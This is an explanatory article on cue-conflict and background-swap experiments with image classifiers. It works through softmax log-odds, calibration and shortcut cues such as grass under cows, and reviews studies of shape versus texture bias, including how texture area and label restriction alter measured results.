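# Cue-conflict and background-swap experiments: when image classifiers are confidently wrong because of a shortcut

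## How a classifier's confidence can follow a cue instead of the object

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. The best known collection, ImageNet, covers a thousand categories of objects and animals in its standard version. Objects in these photographs rarely appear alone. Cows, for example, tend to stand on grass, so a network can reduce its errors during training by using the grass as well as the cow.

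Cue-conflict and background-swap experiments separate an object from the cues that usually accompany it. A researcher gives the object the surface texture of something else, for example, or pastes it onto a different scene, then records the label the classifier assigns. The researcher may also record the probability the classifier attaches to that label, but many of the best-known studies report only accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. A wrong label lowers accuracy by the same amount whether its probability was 51% or 99%, yet the difference matters to anyone who uses the probability to decide which predictions a human should check.

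### From scores to probabilities

For every label on its list, the network computes a score called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the whole set of logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

probability of a label = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all labels

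The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. If a toy classifier with two labels, "cow" and "camel", produces logits of 4 and 2 for a photograph, the softmax gives 88.1% for "cow" and 11.9% for "camel". The classifier predicts "cow", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it predicts, is 88.1%. Logits of 104 and 102 would give the same percentages, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

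Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two labels. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the sum cancels and the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, here 2. With only two labels, the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back to probability. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 to 90%, about 4.6 to 99%, and about 6.9 to 99.9%. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) uses the conversion for 90% to set a decision threshold. With a thousand labels, the difference between two logits still gives the log-odds of that pair, but confidence also depends on all the other logits. For example, confidence in "cow" can fall because the logit for "ox" has risen, even if the log-odds between "cow" and "camel" haven't changed.

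A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, which the softmax does not guarantee. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. They recommend temperature scaling, which rescales all the logits by a single number that researchers fit on held-out images. This changes every log-odds value by the same factor, so confidence changes but accuracy does not, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling before its search to try to ensure that the confident errors it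 found were systematic mistakes and not a by-product of poor calibration. However, temperature scaling corrects confidence on average over many images, so a classifier can be well calibrated overall and still be confidently wrong on an unusual minority of them.

### Cows on grass

A spurious cue is an image feature that goes with a label in the training data but does not define it. Grass is the usual example. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe networks that seem to classify cows well but fail on cows outside grassy landscapes. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, detecting grass solves much of the task. Relying on grass is then a shortcut, their term for a decision rule that performs well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically.

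The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed the five highest-scoring labels that a commercial labelling service gave to each of several photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the list began with "Cow", at 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, it included "Water" and "Beach" but not "Cow". The example shows very little about confidence. The five scores for one photograph add up to nearly 5, so they cannot come from a single softmax. The lowest scores printed for the seaside photographs were 0.97 and 0.94, so "Cow" could have scored just below that and still have missed the list.

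Their main experiment was larger and measured accuracy. They trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and tested it at the same locations and at new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at the same locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped the photographs to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Lighting and camera angles also change with location, so the comparison shows that recognition is less accurate in new places but doesn't isolate the background as the reason.

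Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. Some definitions are causal. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes features with no causal relationship to the class, such as the ski mask and the Alps in a photograph that a model labels "ski" although it contains no skis. Other definitions are based on stability. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a feature is unstable if its relationship with the label changes between environments. Grass is a shortcut for recognizing cows under either definition, and networks learn to use it because it is good evidence for a cow in most photographs.

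### The two-cue model

A simple model shows how such evidence can combine. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "cow" given a photograph is proportional to how common cows are, multiplied by how likely the photograph's features are if it shows a cow. Suppose the features come in two parts, the animal and the ground, and suppose that the two are independent given the label: among photographs of cows, the animal's appearance carries no information about the ground, and the same holds for camels. The likelihood then splits into a product of two factors. Dividing the result for the true label by the result for its rival, and taking logarithms, turns the products into a sum:

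log-odds of the true label = prior + object evidence + cue evidence

The prior is the log-odds before anyone looks at the picture, and is zero if both labels are equally common. Object evidence is how much the object adds to the score of its true label. Cue evidence is how much the grass or sand adds to that score, and is negative when the cue favours the wrong label. Each of these two evidence terms is the logarithm of how many times more likely the feature is under the true label than under the other. The statistician I. J. Good popularised this quantity as the "weight of evidence", as *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recounts. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves a version of the formula for one stable and one unstable feature. This version adds the log-odds that each feature gives by itself, then subtracts the prior once because it would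 otherwise be counted twice.

Suppose that a cow contributes object evidence of +2, and that the prior is zero.

| Object evidence | Cue evidence | Log-odds of "cow" | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 (neutral ground) | +2 | "cow", 88.1% |
| +2 | +3 (grass) | +5 | "cow", 99.3% |
| +2 | −3 (sand) | −1 | "camel", 73.1% |
| +2 | −6 (stronger sand cue) | −4 | "camel", 98.2% |

The cow contributes the same +2 in every row. So a classifier can be 98.2% confident in the wrong label even when it has detected the cow correctly and given it the usual weight.

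Cue evidence of 3 is plausible. If 95% of the cows in the training data stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, the evidence from sand is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 in favour of "camel". A classifier that answers "camel" at roughly 73% is then calibrated on its training data: among training photographs with that much evidence for a cow and that much sand, about 73% do show camels. If the test set contains only cows on sand, every one of these predictions is wrong, but the classifier's confidence is still 73%.

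The same arithmetic shows that low accuracy does not by itself imply confident errors. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* includes an experiment on artificial data in which a stable feature matched the label 75% of the time everywhere. An unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. An ordinary network scored 9.9% on the test set, almost exactly what it would score by always following the unstable feature. If the training sets are equally large, the unstable feature is worth about 1.55 in log-odds and the stable one about 1.10. By this arithmetic, a classifier would follow the unstable feature whenever the two conflict, but with only 61% confidence. The experiment recorded accuracy, so the network's actual confidence is unknown.

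Adding the separate weights of the object and the cue is exact only if the two kinds of evidence are independent given the label. Suppose cows on grass usually have their heads down to graze, while cows in barns face the camera. Posture and grass then overlap as evidence, and adding their separate weights counts the overlap twice. The general rule is to add the evidence from the object to the evidence from the cue *given* that object. Two pieces of evidence can also be decisive together when their separate weights are both zero. For example, if a label depends on whether two fair coins match, seeing one coin gives no information about the label, but seeing both determines it.

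### Do real networks add evidence?

Many networks compute features at each position of a grid laid over the image, average them, and apply a linear function to get the logits. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) shows that the logits for the whole image are then exactly the average of the logits computed at each grid position. *OFBD* (2026), a method for reducing background bias, likewise writes an image's features as the sum of a foreground part and a background part.

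But a sum over positions is not a sum over object and background, because the features at each position already mix in their surroundings. Karjauv measured how often at least one background position favoured the true label. In two networks that pass information across the image by a mechanism called self-attention, this happened in 89.2% and 90.3% of ImageNet photographs. After he covered the object, the figures dropped to 35.8% and 37.9%. Much of what looked like background evidence had come from the object. (He counted top labels at grid positions here and did not measure probabilities.)

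In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested additivity more directly, using the logits. They masked patches of an image one at a time, then all together, and checked whether the sum of the separate logit changes predicted the joint change. In VGG-16, an older network, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper, more accurate networks. The two-cue model is therefore a fair first approximation, but probably a rougher one for those networks.

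### Why large changes can look small

A given change in log-odds moves the probability less near 0 and 1 than near 50%. Adding one unit of log-odds raises the probability by more than 20 percentage points near 50%, but by less than one point near 99%. If a background change lowers the log-odds from 8 to 5, confidence falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%. The same three-unit drop would take confidence from 82% to 18%. A table of average probabilities would make the cue look harmless in the first case and decisive in the second, though its effect on the log-odds is the same.

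The compression hides the object's contribution as readily as the cue's. In the last row of the table above, removing the cow and leaving the sand raises confidence in "camel" only from 98.2% to 99.8%, although the cow had been contributing its full +2. On a neutral background, the same +2 raises confidence in "cow" from 50% to 88.1%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, define a two-label classifier's confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted label, which is zero at a probability of 50%. Their margin is the same number, made negative if the prediction is wrong. The sign is useful in swap experiments because a cue can flip the answer without changing average confidence. For example, log-odds of +1 and −1 for the true label both give the predicted label a probability of 73.1%.

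### Two meanings of a strong cue

People call a cue strong in two senses. Cue amount is how much of the cue is visible in an image, such as the area covered by sand, and it varies from image to image. Cue-label correlation is how reliably the cue appeared with the label in the training data, and it is fixed once training ends.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested separately how a feature's pixel count and its frequency in training affect a network's choice. They trained networks on artificial images in which each class combined two simple features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, and then showed the networks features from different classes together. The networks tended to choose the class whose feature had more pixels. When pixel counts were equal, they chose a feature's class less often if the feature had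 appeared in fewer of that class's training images. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that a standard network relied too heavily on the colour of a large circle even when the colour of a smaller square predicted the label better. The circle was also large during training, so this result doesn't separate the effect of what the network learned from the effect of the circle's size in the test image. These experiments recorded the predicted labels, not their probabilities.

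The −6 in the worked example could come from either the cue's reliability or its area. For reliability alone to justify −6, the cue would need to be right in about 399 of 400 training images. A classifier that averages over positions might instead reach −6 through area. If every patch of sand counts equally, sand could contribute −3 when it fills 40% of the picture and −6 when it fills 80%. But once a photograph plainly shows a beach, more sand adds almost no information about the animal, so a classifier that counts each patch as new evidence will be overconfident.

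The two senses are also hard to separate in training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that raising the correlation between a shortcut and the label also raised the shortcut's availability, a measure of how readily a network picks up a feature.

### Three claims and the experiments they need

Three claims about shortcuts need separate experiments: that the cue changes the classifier's confidence, that the cue affects confidence more than the object does, and that the object barely affects confidence. Each claim can be true without the next, but discussions of shortcuts often fail to distinguish them.

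A researcher can show that the cue changes confidence by varying the cue and keeping the object the same, for instance by placing the same cut-out cow on grass and then on sand. In the two-cue model, subtracting one image's log-odds from the other's cancels the prior and the object evidence, leaving only the difference in cue evidence. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, used paired swaps on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, and found that the background changes the gap between the two highest logits. They also swapped in backgrounds of the same type as a control, since cutting and pasting could itself disturb a classifier. The size of such effects depends heavily on the classifier. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that background changes lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points for a classifier built from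 an image generator and by about 2 points for a more conventional model.

A cue can change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. If the object contributes +8 to the log-odds of "cow" and the cue's contribution changes from +3 to −3, the log-odds fall from 11 to 5, and the classifier still predicts "cow" with 99.3% confidence. An experiment can show that the cue outweighs the object only if the two favor different labels, as in images that combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The predicted label then shows which one outweighed the other but not by how much, because predictions at 51% and 99% confidence count the same and the outcome depends on how much of each the image contains.

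The object can still affect the classifier's confidence when the cue determines the label. With object evidence of +2 and cue evidence of −3, the classifier predicts "camel" at 73.1%. Without the cow, it predicts "camel" at 95.3%, so the cow lowered its confidence by 22 points. One proposed way to gauge the object's share is to classify the object by itself. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) pairs a classifier for the full image with one for the foreground alone. It gives as an expectation, not a measurement, that the foreground probability will be much higher when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place. Because the foreground classifier is a separate model, its probability is not the object evidence inside the full-image classifier.

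To show that confidence barely responds to the object, a researcher has to vary the object's strength at several levels of the cue, including levels where the probability is nowhere near 0 or 1. Testing only against an overwhelming cue would make almost any classifier seem unresponsive to the object, as happened with the cow on the strongest sand. If the log-odds stay flat as the object changes, the classifier barely uses the object, but if only the probabilities stay flat, the cause may be compression at the end of the scale. Hermann and colleagues built such a grid with artificial data, crossing 30 values of the defining feature with 30 values of the shortcut. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, since some reliance on an informative cue is correct. They recorded which label the network chose in each of the 900 cells, but a test of confidence would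 also need the log-odds.

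## Images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both favour "cat", so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them the classifier used. One way to find out is to remove the texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave networks black silhouettes and line drawings of objects, and the networks recognised far fewer of them than people did. But networks cope badly with any picture that looks very unlike their training photographs, so these failures could have had little to do with texture itself. The researchers therefore put the wrong texture in the picture instead of none. Their cue-conflict images have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (The CNNs of the title are convolutional neural networks,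 then the standard design for image classifiers.)

### How the images are made

The test uses 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, elephant, bear and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, knife, bottle and keyboard). The shapes come from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and the textures come from another 48 pictures, three per category. For an animal, the texture is typically a patch of skin or fur that fills the frame. A bottle has no comparable surface pattern, so its texture is a picture of many bottles side by side.

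The four networks in the main test were AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all published between 2012 and 2015 and trained on ImageNet. The researchers replaced any shape or texture picture that at least one of the four misclassified. So when a network answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin, it does so despite recognising the original photograph of the cat.

A technique called style transfer then merges one shape picture with one texture picture. It uses a separate network whose units respond to visual features such as edges and patterns. The layout of the object photograph is captured by recording which units respond at which positions. For the texture picture, the technique records only how strongly pairs of units respond together across the whole picture, which describes a surface but not where anything is. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new image until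 its layout resembles that of the photograph and its surface statistics resemble those of the texture picture. Because those statistics cover the whole frame, the texture spreads over the white background as well as the object.

The 160 shapes and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairings. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, for example a bicycle with a bicycle texture. In the other 1,200, the shape and texture conflict.

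Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture. The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, to match those labels to the 16 categories. "Tabby cat", for example, counts as "cat". The researchers do not give a rule for combining the probabilities of several labels in one category, though the rule can change the answer. If three breeds of dog have 20% each and "Indian elephant" has 30%, the elephant has the highest single label, but "dog" wins if the probabilities are added.

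### What shape bias counts

The standard score for these images is shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation excludes answers that match neither category. A network that gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 400 others has a shape bias of 25%. The score uses only the predicted labels, not their probabilities.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people still mostly chose the shape when told to ignore it and click on the texture. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also had a texture bias, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

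Much of this preference comes from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer had given every photograph the look of a randomly chosen painting. This brought texture's cue-label correlation close to zero, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It put the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the painted versions when it was trained and tested on those. Small patches of surface are therefore good evidence of the label in ordinary photographs, just as grass is good evidence of a cow.

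A classifier with a low shape bias can have almost any level of confidence. Suppose that ResNet-50's log-odds of the texture category over the shape category follow a bell curve across images, and ignore images where a third category wins. A shape bias of 22.1% then puts the average 0.77 standard deviations on the texture side, whatever the standard deviation is. If the standard deviation is 1, the average log-odds are 0.77, which corresponds to 68% for texture and 32% for shape. If it is 10, they are 7.7, and texture gets more than 99.9%.

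### One cat with elephant skin

The paper's opening figure does give probabilities, for a ResNet-50 and three images.

| Image | Three most probable labels | Left for all other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin alone | Indian elephant 81.4%, indri 10.3%, black swan 8.2% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | tabby cat 71.1%, grey fox 17.3%, Siamese cat 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | Indian elephant 63.9%, indri 26.4%, black swan 9.6% | 0.1% |

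These percentages are probably softmax probabilities over all 1,000 labels, though Geirhos and colleagues do not say so. The top three for the ordinary cat add up to 91.7%, whereas they would add up to 100% if each image's top three had been rescaled to that total. If the figures are softmax probabilities, ImageNet's cat labels together received about 0.1% for the cat with elephant skin, or at most 0.25% allowing for rounding.

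The network's confidence in "Indian elephant" was still 17.5 percentage points lower when the cat's shape was present than for the skin alone. None of that difference went to a cat. "Indri", a kind of lemur, gained 16.1 points and "black swan" gained 1.4. The shape may therefore have weakened the wrong answer without making the right one more likely to be chosen, but style transfer also redraws the skin, and that alone could shift the percentages.

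Changing the surface to elephant skin moved the log-odds between "tabby cat" and "Indian elephant" by at least 8.6. In the ordinary photograph, "Indian elephant" was given a probability of at most 3.3%, so the log-odds favoured "tabby cat" by about 3.1 or more. With elephant skin, they favoured "Indian elephant" by at least 5.5. A shift of 8.6 is enough to take a two-label classifier from 98.7% confidence in one answer to 98.7% in the other.

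No comparable figure is available for the cat's shape. Its effect would be the difference between the first and third rows of the table, but in both rows the cat labels share a remainder too small to measure. The shape could have raised their probability a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%, without putting any of them in the top three. That would be an increase of 6.9 units of log-odds, not much less than the minimum effect of the texture. The researchers also picked this example to illustrate their point, so it doesn't show ResNet-50's typical confidence over the 1,200 conflict images.

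### Forty textured silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, recorded the probabilities that the network VGG-19 gave for 40 images. They made the images by filling silhouettes, 20 of animals and 20 of artifacts, with the texture of a different object. One was a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and another was a camel with zebra stripes. Every shape and texture belonged to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so VGG-19 had a label for both.

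| | 20 artifacts | 20 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the shape label | 17.90% | 1.75% |
| Mean probability of the texture label | 3.22% | 3.73% |
| Mean probability left for all other labels | 78.88% | 94.52% |
| Images where the shape label beat the texture label | 14 | 3 |
| Mean rank of the shape label | 86.70 | 330.50 |
| Mean rank of the texture label | 249.95 | 65.30 |

They report that the correct label for an ordinary photograph normally gets a probability of 90% or more. Here the shape label ranked 209th on average over the 40 images. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in five images, the texture in four and neither in the remaining 31. The usual formula counts only the nine answers that matched shape or texture, which gives a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%. This is higher than that of any of the four networks in the style-transfer test, but it is weak evidence that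 the network prefers shape, because it is based on so few answers and the texture label had a higher probability than the shape label in 23 of the 40 images.

The averages also imply that VGG-19's confidence averaged less than 35% on the four images where texture won. The probabilities of the texture labels add up to 139 percentage points over all 40 images, so the average would be below 35% even if the whole total came from those four. VGG-19 was more confident in a few of its shape answers. For an abacus and a trombone, Baker and colleagues report probabilities for the shape label close to those for ordinary photographs.

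Many of the other answers seem to have nothing to do with either cue. For an airplane filled with otter fur, the top three labels were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", while "airplane" got 0.0002%, far below the 0.1% it would get if all labels were equally probable. A hammer was labeled "parachute" and an apron "electric guitar", both with probabilities that the researchers describe as high. The averages in the table can't show how high, because the remaining 79% or 95% could belong mostly to one label or be spread across hundreds.

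In a related experiment with glass figurines, VGG-19 labelled a photograph of a glass grand piano "radio telescope" with 53.07% confidence and "grand piano" with 20.58%. For most of the 20 figurines, the correct label got less than 0.1%. Several of the wrong labels fit the material. For example, "water jug" and "pitcher" were among the top five for a glass peacock. The 53.07% for an unrelated label again comes from a single image, and that image had no deliberate conflict between two ImageNet categories.

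The gap between artifacts and animals could reflect how reliably texture goes with each label in training. Baker and colleagues point out that a sofa can have upholstery of any pattern, while one leopard's fur looks much like another's. A network might therefore learn to give less weight to the surface of artifacts. In the two-cue model, zebra stripes would then be strong evidence against "camel", while golf-ball dimples would be only weak evidence against "teapot". Baker and colleagues also suggest that outlines are less useful for animals because an animal's outline changes with its pose. Either explanation fits the averages, because weaker evidence from shape and stronger evidence from texture have the same effect on the model's sum.

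### Texture over the whole image or only inside the outline

"Indian elephant" received 63.9% for the cat with elephant skin, while the texture labels in the silhouette experiment averaged about 3.5%. The most visible difference between the two designs is how much of the image the texture covers. Style transfer spreads it over the whole image, but a filled silhouette has it only inside the outline, on a plain background, so the cue amount is larger with style transfer.

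Two other comparisons suggest that the area covered by the texture matters. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues filled their silhouettes with textures and found that the networks preferred texture less strongly than with the style-transfer images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) started with style-transfer images and masked the texture out of the background. This raised shape bias by as much as training networks on stylised images and testing them on the unmasked images. Both comparisons used predicted labels, so they show that the networks' answers changed, but not whether their confidence did.

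The area a texture covers could change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. In a toy example, a texture fills the frame and its label's logit is 10 units above those of the other 999 labels, which are all equal. The softmax then gives the texture label 95.7%. If the same texture fills only a third of the frame, the classifier averages its evidence over positions, and the rest of the image favours no label, the lead shrinks to 3.3 units and confidence drops to 2.7%. The texture label still ranks first, because every other label has only about 0.1%. In real silhouettes the outline also adds evidence, and a few rival labels can easily overtake the texture label when its lead is this small.

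Confidence also depends on the number of labels. With 16 labels instead of 1,000, a lead of 3.3 units would give 65% confidence, because only 15 other labels would share the remaining probability. Limiting the choice to 16 labels also hides the unrelated answers that were so common with the silhouettes. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which scored the style-transfer images over the full list of labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21%, and neither in the other three quarters.

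The designs also differ in other ways. Style transfer keeps some of the contours inside an object, such as a cat's eyes, while a filled silhouette loses them all. The style-transfer researchers had also checked that their networks recognised each source picture. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from area alone. But VGG-19 gave four texture-driven answers to the silhouettes, with an average confidence below 35%, so a texture-driven answer need not be a confident one, however strongly the network prefers texture over shape.

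### Newer models

These figures describe networks from 2015 or earlier, and shape bias now varies much more between models. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report a shape bias of 20% to 40% for typical networks. They raised a ResNet-50 from 34% to 90% by training it on images that start out blurred, faint and almost colourless and become clearer over time, as a child's vision does. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model to answer questions about pictures, tend to fall in between. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked such models to pick one of the 16 categories and found shape biases from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8%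 for a version of InstructBLIP. Rewording the question moved one model's score by 23 percentage points. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones may score differently. Among the large image networks that Kim and colleagues tested on the same images in 2026, the OpenCLIP models, trained on captioned pictures, showed no clear overall preference, while the DINOv2 models, trained without captions, favoured shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard image networks favour texture on its own set of conflict images, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what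 the older scores mean and argue that those networks rely mainly on local details of shape.

Gavrikov and colleagues also measured confidence, and their results differ sharply from those for the silhouettes. They labelled the 16 options with letters and applied a softmax to the language model's scores for each letter. They could do this for three models: LLaVA-NeXT 7B, InternVL-Chat 1.1 and MoE-LLaVA-Phi2. In all three, the probabilities of the shape and texture options were almost always close to either 0 or 1, so the models were usually highly confident when they chose the texture.

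The researchers conclude that the language model effectively ignores the losing cue. The near-certain probabilities alone don't establish this, because a lead of 10 units in log-odds gives almost the same probability as a lead of 6, and the losing cue could account for the difference. The second-ranked answers are better evidence. If the losing cue still had much influence, it should often have come second, but in LLaVA-NeXT 7B the second-ranked answer did not match it in 70.7% of cases. The high confidence is harder to compare with VGG-19's, because these models had only 16 options and the texture covered the whole image.

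## How texture area and the choice of labels change the result

When a network labels a cat with elephant skin as "elephant", it may do so because the texture fills the whole frame, so the image shows more elephant skin than cat. Wolff and Wolff tested how much of the preference for texture comes from this imbalance by changing how much texture each of the published cue-conflict images showed. They used the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 throughout, so only the test images varied.

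### Removing texture from the background

Painting the background white, so that texture remained only inside the object, raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. Wolff and Wolff then shrank the masked object. Halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its outline, so they expected shape bias to rise further. It rose to 87.7% at half size and 89.1% at quarter size.

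They also give the share of images for which the network named either the shape or the texture class. Multiplying that share by the shape bias gives the approximate counts below.

| Version of the images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Masked, landscape background | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55.2% |
| Masked, white background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
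| Masked, half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| Masked, quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

When the object shrank from half size to quarter size, the network gave fewer shape answers, but its shape bias rose because texture answers fell by a larger proportion. A shape bias of 89.1% therefore doesn't mean the network recognised most of the shapes. Shrinking an object also makes the grain of its texture finer, so some of the lost texture answers may be due to the unfamiliar scale rather than the smaller area.

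A white background also makes the outline stand out. The landscape version gives a rough estimate of this effect. Shape bias was 55.2% with a landscape behind the object, so about three quarters of the rise from 21.4% to 66.3% did not depend on a plain background.

When Wolff and Wolff faded the original background back in, texture preference rose roughly linearly. That trend is in the share of answers, so it doesn't establish how much the log-odds changed. If the log-odds again follow a bell curve, and masking moves the curve without widening it, going from 21.4% to 66.3% requires a shift of 1.2 standard deviations. That is 1.2 units of log-odds if the standard deviation is 1, and 12 if it is 10.

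In an independent study, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) found the same direction of change with a different measure. They faded out the background in six steps and measured shape bias without using labels. They compared the network's internal representation of each image with those of two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and counted how often the same-shape image was more similar. Shape bias rose at every step in all the networks they tested. However, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 started at about 2% and ended only slightly above 50%, while several other models reached 70% to 80%. They report a very similar pattern when they applied the original labelling procedure to the networks trained with labels.

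These results seem to conflict with the silhouette control, in which Geirhos and colleagues still found a preference for texture. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, which a masked style-transfer image partly keeps but a filled silhouette lacks.

### Noise and reliability in artificial images

Factors other than area also influence the choice. Wolff and Wolff's artificial images used ten simple features: three shapes, four coloured circles and three textures. Pairing these in every possible way gave 45 classes. They divided the classes among nine training sets so that each feature appeared once in each set, then trained a small network, ResNet-18, on each set and tested it on all 45 pairs. A feature's preference score was the number of times the network chose its class, divided by the number of times the feature appeared.

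Features with more pixels had an advantage regardless of which features they were. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. Once the researchers controlled for size, the networks showed no general preference for shape, texture or colour.

They then held size constant and made one feature less distinctive. The more the blue circle's hue varied from image to image, the lower its score. Shifting its colour towards green lowered the scores of both the blue and the green circle. The two-cue model would predict this second result, since a bluish-green circle is nearly as likely under either class and so is weak evidence for either. They summarise their results as preference = signal − noise, where signal is the pixel count and noise combines variation, overlap and how often the feature is missing from its class's training images. They did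 not fit weights to these terms, so the formula gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

Classifiers can still rely on a small, consistent cue over a large one. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Wolff and Wolff added a single pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. Networks trained on these images relied on the pixel and largely failed to recognise digits without it. In an earlier study that they were trying to reproduce, removing the pixel had cut accuracy from 100% to 13%, with chance at about 10%. Wolff and Wolff then trained networks only on digits that looked much like the average for their class. These networks learned the digits themselves and classified them fairly accurately without the pixel. Since the pixel stayed the same size, the difference came from how much the digits varied.

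All of these experiments recorded choices or accuracy, not probabilities.

### Choosing among fewer labels

The result depends on which labels the researcher allows the network to use, as well as on texture area. The original test discards most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and keeps only those that belong to its 16 categories. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose three most probable labels for a picture of a cat are, in order, "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If "rabbit" is not among the permitted labels, the test records "cat", and the network appears to have recognised the animal.

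Averaged over ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, they report these figures for the original cue-conflict images:

| Labels the network may use | Shape class named | Texture class named |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4% | 21% |
| Restricted set | 20% | 30% |

Restricting the labels turns many unrelated answers into shape or texture answers, doubling their share from 25% to 50% of images. It also seems to raise shape bias from 16% (4/25) to 40% (20/50), but the size of this increase is doubtful because the same paper's results for individual networks show much smaller changes. ResNet-50's shape bias rises only from 19.4% to 22.2%, and 13 of the 14 convolutional networks stay below 30% with restricted labels, so their average cannot be near 40%.

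Restriction can inflate confidence far more than it changes the choice. Suppose that a network gives "rabbit" 60%, "elephant" 4%, "cat" 1%, and the remaining 35% to hundreds of other labels. If a researcher allows only "elephant" and "cat" and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the calculation is:

- elephant: 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%
- cat: 1 / (4 + 1) = 20%

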